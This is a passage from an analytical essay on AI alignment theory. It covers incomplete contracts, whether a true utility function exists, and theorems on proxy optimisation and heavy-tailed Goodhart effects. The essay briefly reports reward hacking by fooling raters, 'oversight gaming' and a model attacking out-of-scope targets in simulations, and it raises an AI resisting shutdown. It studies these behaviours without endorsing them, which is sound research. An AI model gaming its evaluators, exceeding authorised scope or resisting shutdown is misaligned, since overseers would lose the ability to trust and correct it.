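Economists and lawyers have studied this difficulty in contracts for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare writing a reward function for an AI with writing a contract for an employee. A complete contract would specify what the employee gets for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people don't foresee every situation, thinking through and drafting more clauses costs money, and courts can't enforce clauses about things they can't verify.

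Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't intend to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, and they didn't intend to make the buyer pay if the peas arrive rotten.

People sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill in the missing terms later. Adding a precise term can also make things worse. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they put less effort into teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better.

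Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier AI safety work to illustrate how people cope with gaps in contracts. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract pays per box and never mentions vases would walk around the vase. She knows that her community's laws and customs add implied terms to the contract, and that people would hold her responsible if she broke the vase.

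A rule against breaking vases would not be enough either. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so that nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI that can predict what the relevant community would judge wrongful in the situation at hand, rather than one that developers have programmed with a single community's norms. The AI should count such a judgement against an action, much as people feel guilt even when nobody catches them.

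They argue that a community's norms emerge from how its members interact and can't be reduced to their individual preferences. Yet they define a misaligned AI as one that acts on a reward function different from "the true welfare of relevant humans", which is the same as V. Their proposal makes little use of this definition. The person carrying boxes needs to know what people around her would consider careless, and she can know that without an account of anyone's true welfare.

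Predicted disapproval can itself become a proxy, because a robot can avoid disapproval by hiding the damage, just as the robot in Steiner's example fooled its raters by blocking the camera. Requiring people to judge with full information rules out some of these tricks, but someone then has to say which information is relevant.

### Whether a rule's purpose brings V back

METR refers to "expected" constraints and OpenAI to the "spirit" of instructions. OpenAI also uses the term "oversight gaming" for when a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts in a way that undermines "the intended meaning of the evaluation result". Each phrase refers to something the rule's author had in mind but didn't write down.

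Eastern Eye reports that in the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An evaluator can close this gap by stating that anything not on the list is out of scope. The institute did state this in some tests, and the model still attacked unlisted targets, which violated even the literal wording of the rule. A list of permissions also has gaps, because a permitted action can defeat the purpose of the permission.

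Someone who believes in V can argue that defining misalignment by written rules still depends on it. To go beyond the letter of a rule, we have to ask what its author really wanted, and a full answer would be the author's true utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also seems to apply, since we can't infer an author's purpose from any amount of text or behaviour without assumptions about how authors make mistakes.

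Someone who reads a rule does have to assume, at least, that its author was trying to achieve something and didn't write the opposite of what they meant. But a purpose need not be a complete utility function. METR keeps its tests hidden so that a program has to work on cases its author hasn't seen. Anyone who knows this can tell that leaking the tests defeats the purpose. They don't need to know whether METR's staff would prefer a more accurate benchmark or a longer holiday, or a world with more art or one with less disease, whereas V would have to rank all of these.

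This purpose is also shared, unlike a person's utility function. Developers and readers rely on it when they use the results. If one of METR's engineers secretly hoped the model would steal the answers, stealing them would still be cheating. When a purpose is unclear, people can often ask about it, as they could have asked Kelly's trainers whether they wanted a clean pool.

When local purposes conflict, somebody has to rank them. Most people would agree, even if they agree on little else, that getting equipment to trauma patients matters more than an ordinary vase. They may not agree about the sacred vase, and then this approach doesn't determine whether a robot that breaks it is misaligned. Using a set of acceptable utility functions leaves similar cases open.

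All the local purposes together would add up to V only if they covered every situation and never contradicted one another, but roles are often meant to conflict. For example, a defence lawyer should argue for acquittal, while a judge should weigh the same evidence impartially. Perhaps some single function justifies both roles, but we can recognise a bad lawyer or a biased judge without finding it. We could also turn any rulebook into a utility function by assigning 1 to whatever it permits and 0 to whatever it forbids, but this wouldn't reveal what is good, just as assigning 1 to each of Alice's actions didn't reveal what she wanted.

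### Following the rules into a catastrophe

OpenAI warns that a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities could cause harm through "unauthorized, misaligned actions" even when no user is malicious. In such cases, unauthorised actions tend to be harmful. But an unauthorised action can also be harmless, and an authorised one can be disastrous, which is the more serious problem for this approach.

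Suppose a water company, to save electricity, lets an AI set its pumps anywhere within a listed range and requires it to report each change. The AI leaves water standing in warm pipes overnight, bacteria grow, and many residents die. The AI followed the letter of its instructions, since every setting was within the range and every report was accurate, but it violated their purpose. The company runs pumps to supply safe water, and a human engineer would have treated safety as an implied term of the instructions.

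Purposes help less in some other cases. Suppose a thousand farms in a region each have an AI that pumps groundwater, and each AI takes only what its permit allows. Together they empty the aquifer, and the region runs out of drinking water. Each system did what its owner wanted and what the regulator approved. We could say that all of them were aligned and that the regulator set the limits too high. This answer is coherent, and a court might assign blame the same way. But it means that "aligned" no longer implies "safe to use", which is the main reason many people care about the word.

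The obvious repair is a rule against contributing to catastrophes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already has something similar, since preventing serious harm is one of its aims, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to serve many different ends "without catastrophically endangering anyone's interests". Such a rule needs a standard for judging outcomes, but a rough one will do. Nearly any reasonable standard would count an empty aquifer as worse than a full one, without having to rank the crops.

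Such a rule also has to specify what an AI may do to prevent a catastrophe. If the AI must use any available means, a farm's AI might break into its neighbours' systems to switch off their pumps, which is the kind of unauthorised action that OpenAI tests for. If the rule only forbids the AI from contributing to a catastrophe, the AI can stop its own pump and tell the farmer why. The other 999 pumps would keep running, so the region would still depend on the regulator to protect its water.

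## Checking the theorems about neglected features

The thousand farm AIs weren't optimising for the aquifer's level. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021, first presented at a conference in 2020) modelled this kind of neglect mathematically. They asked when it hurts people to optimise a proxy U that leaves out some of the things V depends on. The proof of their first theorem is only a few lines long, so we can go through it and see where V comes in.

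### Features and a budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A feature could be one person's well-being or a property of the whole world, such as how much beauty it contains. Each feature has a lowest possible value, called its lower bound.

A cost function, c, measures how much of the available resources each state uses. A state is feasible if its cost is at most 0 and every feature is at or above its lower bound. The cost function is continuous and strictly increasing, so increasing any feature raises the cost. Once the resources run out, the AI can increase one feature only by decreasing another.

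V depends on every feature, while U depends on only some of them. The rest are the unmentioned features. Both functions are continuous and strictly increase with every feature they depend on. The AI starts from the status quo and moves the world through feasible states towards the highest possible U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of these four values, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the values' squares at or below 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in U.

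Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and none of them can go below 0 (the numbers are invented). V is then 16. The AI can use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without changing the other two, which brings V to about 19.5. After that, it can raise U only by lowering diversity and well-being. U is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, but V is then only about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their simulation, where V rose, levelled off and then fell quickly.

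### Why neglected features fall to their minimum

The theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a state with the highest possible U, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. To prove it, suppose a state s has the highest possible U but some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.

1. Lower that feature slightly. U stays the same, because it ignores the feature. The cost falls, because c is strictly increasing, so some resources are now free.
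2. Use them to raise one of the features that U does depend on. Since c is continuous, a small enough increase keeps the cost at or below 0.
3. U is now higher than it was at s. So s didn't have the highest U after all, which contradicts what we supposed.

This proof relies only on the proxy and on what things cost, so it would still work if we deleted V from the model. Someone who thinks people have no true utility function therefore has as much reason to accept the theorem as someone who thinks they do. On this point, the proof supports the commenter who told Steiner that the argument from Goodhart's law had never required true values to exist.

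Neth uses the same fact to extend the theorem to proxies that are only correlated with what people want. Suppose V is x, and U is a different feature, y, that has tended to move together with x. Optimising y drives x to its minimum, however strong the correlation used to be. This result is close to Charles Goodhart's original remark about statistical regularities.

The proof assumes that the features compete for resources. If lowering an unmentioned feature frees no resources, the AI has no reason to lower it. The theorem also shows only that each unmentioned feature ends up at the level that uses the fewest resources, which need not be its worst level. Imagine a town whose AI maximises incomes and ignores surveillance. Street cameras cost money, so the AI removes them all, which horrifies some residents and delights others. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the level that uses the fewest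 resources is always the worst, but only because they assume that V increases with every feature.

Even under that assumption, the result can be good. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, V is x + 2y and U is y. If neither feature can go below 0, the AI ends up with x = 0 and y = 5. V is then 10, its maximum, because each unit of x the AI gave up allowed one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say that driving the unmentioned features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal".

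The theorem therefore gives us an argument against optimising proxies only if we add the premise that it is bad for all the unmentioned features to be at their minimum. Calling that bad requires V or some other standard. Neth compares three conditions that could support the premise, and they differ greatly in how much they require of V.

### Happiness and beauty

It helps to have Neth's main example in view first. The two features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can go below 0. The resource constraint is

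2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each additional unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. V is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so U is x alone. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, which makes V about 6.64.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where V is 6. Along one natural route, the AI first puts the unused resources into happiness and then gives up beauty to get more happiness.

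| Beauty (y) | Most happiness the AI can then get (x) | V = x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

V rises a little and then falls well below its starting point, which is proxy failure. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than 0.08 units of happiness, but the AI does it because U still increases.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, V starts at 4. The AI moves the world to the same corner, where V is about 4.25. This is still much worse than the best feasible state, but slightly better than doing nothing. So whether optimising this proxy does harm depends on where the world starts.

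### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for every number m, the set of states with a V of at least m and a cost of at most 0 is closed and bounded, which means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, if we push the world far enough in any direction, either its cost must rise above 0 or its V must fall below m.

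Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to this condition: for every proxy of this type, every unmentioned feature and every number m, optimising U eventually takes V down to m or lower if that feature's lower bound is low enough. Since m can be any number, the harm has no limit.

Compactness is plausible when trade-offs get worse the further the AI takes them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the change in V per unit of resources spent on it. Under two technical assumptions, they prove that Compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the AI adds more of that feature. One assumption is additive separability, which for V means that the value of extra beauty doesn't depend on how much happiness there is. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, called this "an incredibly strong assumption" (NeurIPS,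 2020). The complaint is fair, but Compactness can hold without additive separability, and the theorem about features falling to their minimum doesn't require it.

Neth has two more serious objections. One is that the theorem establishes harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and in reality it might not be, so Compactness alone doesn't show that a proxy will do harm. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet optimisation from (2, 2) does no harm because beauty can't go below 0. If beauty could fall to −1, V would end up at about 3.29, below its starting value of 4.

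The other objection is that Compactness rules out every utility function that is bounded below. Suppose V can't fall below 0. If m = 0, every feasible state has a V of at least m. But the set of feasible states is unbounded, because lowering a feature of a feasible state always gives another feasible state (Compactness doesn't account for the features' lower bounds). So Compactness fails. Yet there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and proxy optimisation can do harm even if there is.

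Neth illustrates this by replacing V = x + y with

V′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which squeezes all the values into the range between 0 and 1 but keeps every state in the same order. The AI takes the same path and ends in the same corner, and anyone who preferred (3, 3) to that corner still does. But Compactness holds for V and fails for V′. It therefore needs V to be cardinal, and a person who has only a ranking of states can't say whether it holds.

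Much of this trouble comes from asking about every number m. A fairly simple repair, which Neth doesn't discuss, is to use a state t in place of m and require that, for every t, the feasible states at least as good as t form a closed and bounded set. V and V′ rank states identically, so the new condition holds for both or for neither. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof still works, and now shows that if a lower bound is low enough, the AI eventually leaves the world worse than t.

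The repaired condition needs only a ranking, but it doesn't resolve the objection about lower bounds. It also still requires people to rank states that can't occur, such as one with less than no beauty. People's choices and statements could do little to settle such a ranking, so a sceptic about V has good reason to reject even the repaired version.

### Minimal Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that involve only feasible states. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest V has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound, meaning that some resources go to something the proxy ignores.

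By the theorem, every feature left out of U is at its lower bound in any state where U is highest. If Minimal Balance holds, V is not at its highest in any of these states, so fully optimising U never produces the best outcome.

Minimal Balance requires little of V because it depends only on which feasible states are best. Any transformation of V that keeps the same feasible states at the top preserves the condition, even if it reorders the rest.

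Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. V represents the best settlement among all of them, and U the best settlement among only those at the negotiation. A fair settlement for everyone would presumably give something to the people left out. The comparison makes Minimal Balance attractive, but it assumes part of what it is meant to support. Unlike a person left out of a negotiation, a feature has a claim to a share only if someone values it enough, which is what we are trying to establish.

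The conclusion is also weak, because optimisation can fail to reach the best possible world and still improve the actual one. For example, from (2, 2), Minimal Balance holds and optimising happiness is still better than doing nothing.

The conclusion is even weaker if we replace V with a set of acceptable functions. If Minimal Balance holds for each function in the set, optimising U doesn't produce the best outcome under any of them. But the town's bus service wasn't the best outcome under any acceptable function either, though it was an improvement on the status quo under all of them.

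### Actual Balance

Actual Balance is a condition about the status quo. It has two parts:

- Some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in the status quo.
- Every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the status quo.

By the theorem, optimising U leads towards a state in which this feature is at its lower bound, and by the second part, that state is worse than the status quo. If V is continuous, it eventually falls below its starting level and stays there. This is proxy failure relative to the status quo, and it doesn't depend on what would happen if the lower bounds were different.

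Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first, publishing more may well accompany better research, but later the staff flood journals with variations on the same paper. Actual Balance allows the department to accept slightly less significance per paper in exchange for many more papers. It requires only that no feasible number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum.

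Actual Balance requires a ranking but not a cardinal V, and Neth notes that the ranking can be incomplete. Most of it can be missing, because only comparisons between the status quo and states in which the neglected feature is at its minimum matter. The woman who couldn't rank teaching against law can still say that she would be worse off in either career if it destroyed her health.

This also answers part of a criticism by Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*. He argues that we shouldn't classify proxies as successes or failures, because most of them are meant to translate an abstract goal with several meanings into a measure that supposedly has one, which is impossible. He may be right that "research success" has no exact meaning for a publication count to match, but people who disagree about its meaning can still agree that a department whose papers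 contain nothing new is doing worse than it used to.

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on how much the AI can offer in exchange for what is lost. In the happiness and beauty example, it holds starting from (3, 3), because a world without beauty has a V of at most 4.25. If the available resources grow tenfold, so that 2^x + 2^y can be as high as 200, the AI can produce 7.64 units of happiness without any beauty. V then rises from 6 to 7.64, and Actual Balance fails. An AI that is good at finding new resources could therefore make a proxy less harmful by this measure, because under V = x + y, enough happiness can make up for the loss of beauty.

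Some features, however, can't be replaced by anything else. If V were x multiplied by y, a world without beauty would be worth 0 however much happiness it contained. Breathable air is like this for nearly everyone. So Actual Balance is most plausible when the neglected feature is a necessity, and much more debatable when it is one good thing among many. Neth defends it more generally by appeal to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until we know why someone built it. That is a reason to be careful about changing what we can't measure, but it can't show that the status quo is better than every alternative that lacks the neglected feature.

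### When the weights are unsettled

Neth mostly works with a single V and mentions only in passing that the ranking could be incomplete. The calculation that follows extends the happiness and beauty example to a set of acceptable functions, and isn't in Neth's article. Let

V_w = wx + (1 − w)y,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on happiness. At w = 0.5 this represents the same preferences as x + y. At w = 1 it is the proxy itself. We treat a range of weights as reasonable and none of them as correct.

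At the starting point (3, 3), every V_w equals 3, because w × 3 + (1 − w) × 3 = 3. The AI ends up in the corner where x is about 4.248 and y is 0, so V_w is 4.248w there. This means the AI has made things worse according to every V_w with w below 3/4.248, or about 0.706, and better according to those with a higher w.

We can also work out when Minimal Balance holds. At the best state for a given w, shifting a small amount of resources between the two features makes no difference, which gives 2^x = 20w and 2^y = 20(1 − w). Beauty is above 0 there if 20(1 − w) > 1, which means w < 0.95. At higher weights, the best state has no beauty. Three weights illustrate the possibilities.

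| Weight on happiness (w) | V_w at the start, (3, 3) | V_w where the AI ends up | Highest feasible V_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.97 | 3 | 4.12 | 4.12 |

At 0.5, Actual Balance holds and the AI does harm. At 0.8, only Minimal Balance holds, and the AI improves on the status quo but goes too far, since (4, 2) would have been better. At 0.97, neither condition holds and the AI reaches the best feasible state, although beauty disappears in all three cases.

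If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, every acceptable function falls, so the result counts as misaligned under both the strict and lenient standards, and no one has to say which weight is right. If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.8, some acceptable functions fall and others don't, so the result fails the strict standard and passes the lenient one.

The same reasoning works outside this example. If Actual Balance holds for every function in the acceptable set, optimising U eventually makes the world worse than the status quo under all of them. So this theorem can hold without a true utility function, provided that losing the neglected features would make the world worse than it is now under every reasonable reading of people's values.

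Including a single resident who cares only about happiness (w = 1) would make the result pass the lenient standard. The result also depends on the starting point. From (2, 2), every V_w starts at 2, and the dividing line drops to about 0.471. A set of weights ranging from 0.3 to 0.6 would then fall on both sides of the line.

### What the remedies require

Neth also considers how to avoid proxy failure, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Most of the remedies require more of V than showing that the failure occurs does.

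One suggestion is to require only that the AI's preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory, without choosing a utility function for it. The AI will then maximise some utility function. Neth replies that this offers almost no protection, because an AI that kills everyone could satisfy the axioms.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep changing the proxy. In the worst case this fails, because the AI might destroy an enormous amount of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in U. The only guaranteed protection is then to switch the AI off at once, which achieves nothing. They therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it never reduces a feature without putting the freed resources into U. Under this assumption, they prove that if U consists of the features with the highest sensitivity, small increases in U also increase V. People can then let the AI run briefly,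 work out the new sensitivities and give it a new proxy.

The result is even stronger when the proxy changes over time and the AI must hold the unmentioned features constant. At each step, the proxy U contains the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Given Compactness and some assumptions about the shapes of V and c, the world converges to the state with the highest V.

Neth objects that this assumes away the original difficulty. To calculate sensitivities, people have to measure every feature and how V responds to it, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Unsettled weights create a further problem. Suppose the world is at (3.32, 3.32), where the resources have run out, and U can contain only one feature. Happiness has the higher sensitivity if w is above 0.5, and beauty if w is below it. If the acceptable weights lie on both sides of 0.5, the method selects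 happiness for some of them and beauty for others.

A less ambitious remedy, which Neth calls chilling optimisation, is to stop when things start to get worse. People only need to know whether V is going up or down, not how much or why. This seems sensible for public policy. It is harder to apply when the damage appears only after a delay, and an AI might also resist being switched off. In the example, it's unclear when to stop even if everyone sees every effect immediately. Once the AI reaches (3.58, 3) and begins to give up beauty, V_w starts to fall for a weight of 0.5 but keeps rising until (4, 2) for a weight of 0.8.

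The remedy that depends least on V is to hold the unmentioned features constant. From (3, 3), the AI would raise happiness to 3.58 and leave beauty at 3, and V_w would rise for every w above 0. Stopping as soon as any acceptable function falls would lead to the same point if the acceptable weights included 0.5. When U contains several features, the AI may have to trade them against one another, and the weights matter again. But if some features rise and none falls, every function that increases with all of them will rise.

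Holding the unmentioned features constant is hard in practice, because there are presumably many of them and nobody has a list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to research on AI systems that limit their overall effect on the world, but expect that doing this reliably will remain difficult.

Deciding whether to use a proxy at all requires a cardinal V. Measuring what people really care about takes a lot of resources, and Neth suggests comparing the value of those resources with the amount of V lost by optimising U. In the happiness and beauty example, the AI ends about 2.4 below the best feasible state. Finding and maximising V would therefore be worth doing if it used resources worth 1 unit of V, but not if it used resources worth 3. Someone with only a ranking can tell that the proxy loses something, but not whether avoiding the loss is worth the resources.

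### What the model leaves out

All these results concern the long run. The theorem describes where the optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes or how bad things are along the way. V might fall from the first step or rise for decades. Neth recalls the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but adds that it would be foolish to hope we die before the proxy fails. Still, a developer can't use the model to tell whether a particular system has already been optimised too far.

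The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth sketches a way to add it by treating each state as a gamble and each feature as its expected value. This preserves the proofs but ignores how features vary together. People may care, for example, whether happiness and beauty occur in the same possible futures or in different ones.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an AI that is initially ignorant of both V and its environment. It learns about the environment, but gets only limited information about V, through the proxy. They give conditions under which random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable AI that optimises almost any fixed proxy for outcomes produces a catastrophe. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function might rearrange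 the whole world. They also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable.

This setting is more realistic in some ways, but it relies more heavily on V. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by the expected value of V, so V has to be cardinal. They also treat V as a definite function that the AI doesn't know. Someone who thinks no such function exists could adopt the theorem about neglected features unchanged, but not this result.

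Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say they would like to extend their model to cover uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and the combination of several people's preferences. These are mostly the same difficulties that lead people to doubt that V exists. The model also leaves out other agents, so it doesn't cover adversarial cases like Kelly the dolphin.

Finally, the model covers only proxies that ignore some features completely. Neth points out that a proxy can also go wrong by depending on all the right features in too simple a way. If V is a weighted sum of x and y and nobody knows the weights, a designer might use x + y. An AI trained on people's judgements might likewise take every feature into account but weight them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take up Neth's point and study proxies that depend on every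 feature. The proof above doesn't apply to these proxies, because its first step is to lower a feature without changing U, which may be impossible when U depends on every feature.

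## Checking the theorems about error in the proxy

To study proxies that depend on every feature but still get the overall value wrong, researchers usually ignore the features and use the equation from regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the true value plus an error, X:

U = V + X.

All three vary across a population of options, such as the answers a language model might give to a question. An optimiser selects options with a high U, and the theorems concern how high V is for those options. The proof about neglected features still works if we delete V, but here V is part of the model's only equation.

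### When harder selection keeps helping

If V and X are independent and both standard normal, an option that scores u on the proxy has an expected V of u/2, because V and X add up to u and have the same distribution. Expected V therefore rises with the proxy score, so picking the option with the highest U is still the best policy.

If the variances differ but both means are 0, the formula becomes

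E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error has four times the variance of V, an option that scores 5 on the proxy has an expected V of only 1. Selecting harder on this poor proxy still raises expected V.

The argument for u/2 works for any distribution that V and X share, but how the total splits between them depends on the distribution. A total of 20 most likely consists of two values near 10 if the distribution is normal, and of one value near 20 and one ordinary value if it is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, V is the large value half the time, so V still averages 10. If instead X has a much heavier tail than V, the large value is nearly always X.

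### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, suppose V is standard normal, but X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ when x is large. X exceeds 10 in one option per thousand, and V exceeds 10 in fewer than one in 10^23. Nearly every option with U above 10 therefore has a high U because of a large error, and the expected V of these options is only about 0.3. With a threshold of 100, it is about 0.03.

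Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. As the threshold t rises, the expected V of the options with U ≥ t approaches the average V of the whole population, provided that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent draws of X exceeds x about twice as often as a single draw does.
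- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, t^p × Pr(V > t) becomes negligible compared with Pr(X > t).

They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the result is only as bad as not optimising. By contrast, they prove that expected V rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) falls to 0 as t grows. Normal errors meet the last condition, but exponential ones don't.

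El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between U and V among the highest-scoring options. They use "weak Goodhart" for cases where the correlation disappears, making further optimisation useless, and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful.

In one of their strong cases, V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X is independent of V and follows a power law with density proportional to 1/x^β, where β is above 3 and not equal to 4. Expected V first rises, then falls sharply and returns to the population average. To see why the correlation becomes negative, take β = 5, for which errors above a large x exceed it by x/3 on average. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach a U of 10, and the options that do have an average U of about 13.3. An option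 with V = 1 needs an error of only 9, and the options that reach the threshold have an average U of 13. So among the options that pass the threshold, those with lower V tend to have higher U.

A high initial correlation is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough calculation for thick-tailed errors, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if V and X both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation at the top approaches 1.

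### Staying close to the original model

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually don't maximise U alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, in the hope that U is still reliable near it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the trained model's. The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically. Drawing two answers each time and keeping the better one costs about 0.19.

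Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the original model, a trained model can reach any average U at a divergence as close to 0 as we like. Suppose proxy scores start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x², so their average is 2. Suppose also that the trained model behaves like the original, except that once in 100,000 times it gives an answer that scores above a million. The average score rises to about 22, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. If V is light-tailed, its average barely changes.

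Such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best model under the penalty reaches an arbitrarily high V as the penalty weakens, provided that V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution.

Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If the chat model produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. These results suggest that the proxy's errors are light-tailed too, but don't establish it, because the proxy score U can be light-tailed when the true value V and the error X are both heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this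 case is unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take it more seriously, because if V includes rare disasters that the proxy misses, the proxy's errors on those options are enormous.

The method of optimisation also matters. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest U. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds how far this can raise the reward when the tails are moderately heavy (lighter than a power law). The bound grows only as a power of log n, so best-of-n can't reach huge scores at almost no divergence. But a bound on the proxy's score doesn't show that V improves.

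### When the error depends on V

Independence means that knowing an option's V would tell us nothing about its error. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this, and they give an example in which V is standard normal. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The error averages 0 at every level of V and has light tails, yet expected V doesn't rise without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter. Options with V above 1 have no error to raise their proxy scores, so at high scores they are outnumbered by ordinary options with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as 0. It is actually 1, because the ordinary options with V closest to 1 need the least error to reach a high score, but their point still holds because the limit is finite.

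El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which V is always negative and the error has a thicker tail where V is lower. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of V, but expected V falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence more systematically and changes the definitions. It classifies a case mainly by what happens to expected V. In benign Goodhart, the correlation disappears but expected V still approaches its maximum. In weak Goodhart, expected V stays below some level short of the maximum, and in strong Goodhart it approaches the minimum. The last column of this table applies these definitions to the 2024 cases.

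| V | Error | Expected V as selection gets stronger | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays constant | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Always negative | Power law, thicker where V is lower | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

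Majka and El-Mhamdi prove results for two kinds of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is greater than b, the expected V of options with U above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

so harder selection keeps helping whatever the covariance. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both tails are light. That is too broad, since Kwa and colleagues' example has light tails and dependence but isn't jointly normal.

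In the second, V has an exponential distribution, X follows a power law with density proportional to 1/x^b, and large errors occur mostly where V is small. As the threshold m rises, expected V falls towards its minimum of 0, roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). If the smallest possible error is 1, expected V at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. A larger b gives a lighter tail, so here a lighter tail lowers expected V more. The paper leaves open what happens when V is heavy-tailed and the error depends on it.

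### An argument for limiting all optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these results to argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. It argues that some error is inevitable, and that strong Goodhart is avoidable only if this error has a thinner tail than V. It considers a thinner tail unlikely because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained. Nobody can check this, because nobody can write V down. The paper therefore treats strong Goodhart as a "plausible default" and recommends stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

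The theorems support only part of this. They show that heavy-tailed errors can make optimisation useless or harmful, but a tail isn't necessarily heavy just because we don't know how heavy it is. Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case shows that the direction of the effect can also depend on how the error varies with V. Marklund and colleagues proved that limiting an AI's capabilities can make a proxy useful, but their result doesn't tell developers which limit is right for their proxy. Developers who don't know where the danger begins can't tell whether a limit leaves enough margin.

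*Take Goodhart Seriously* also grants that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. If there is no V, the tail of the error U − V is undefined, not just unknowable, so the condition for avoiding strong Goodhart is neither met nor violated. There may still be good reasons to limit optimisation, but we can't get them from these theorems until we put something in V's place.

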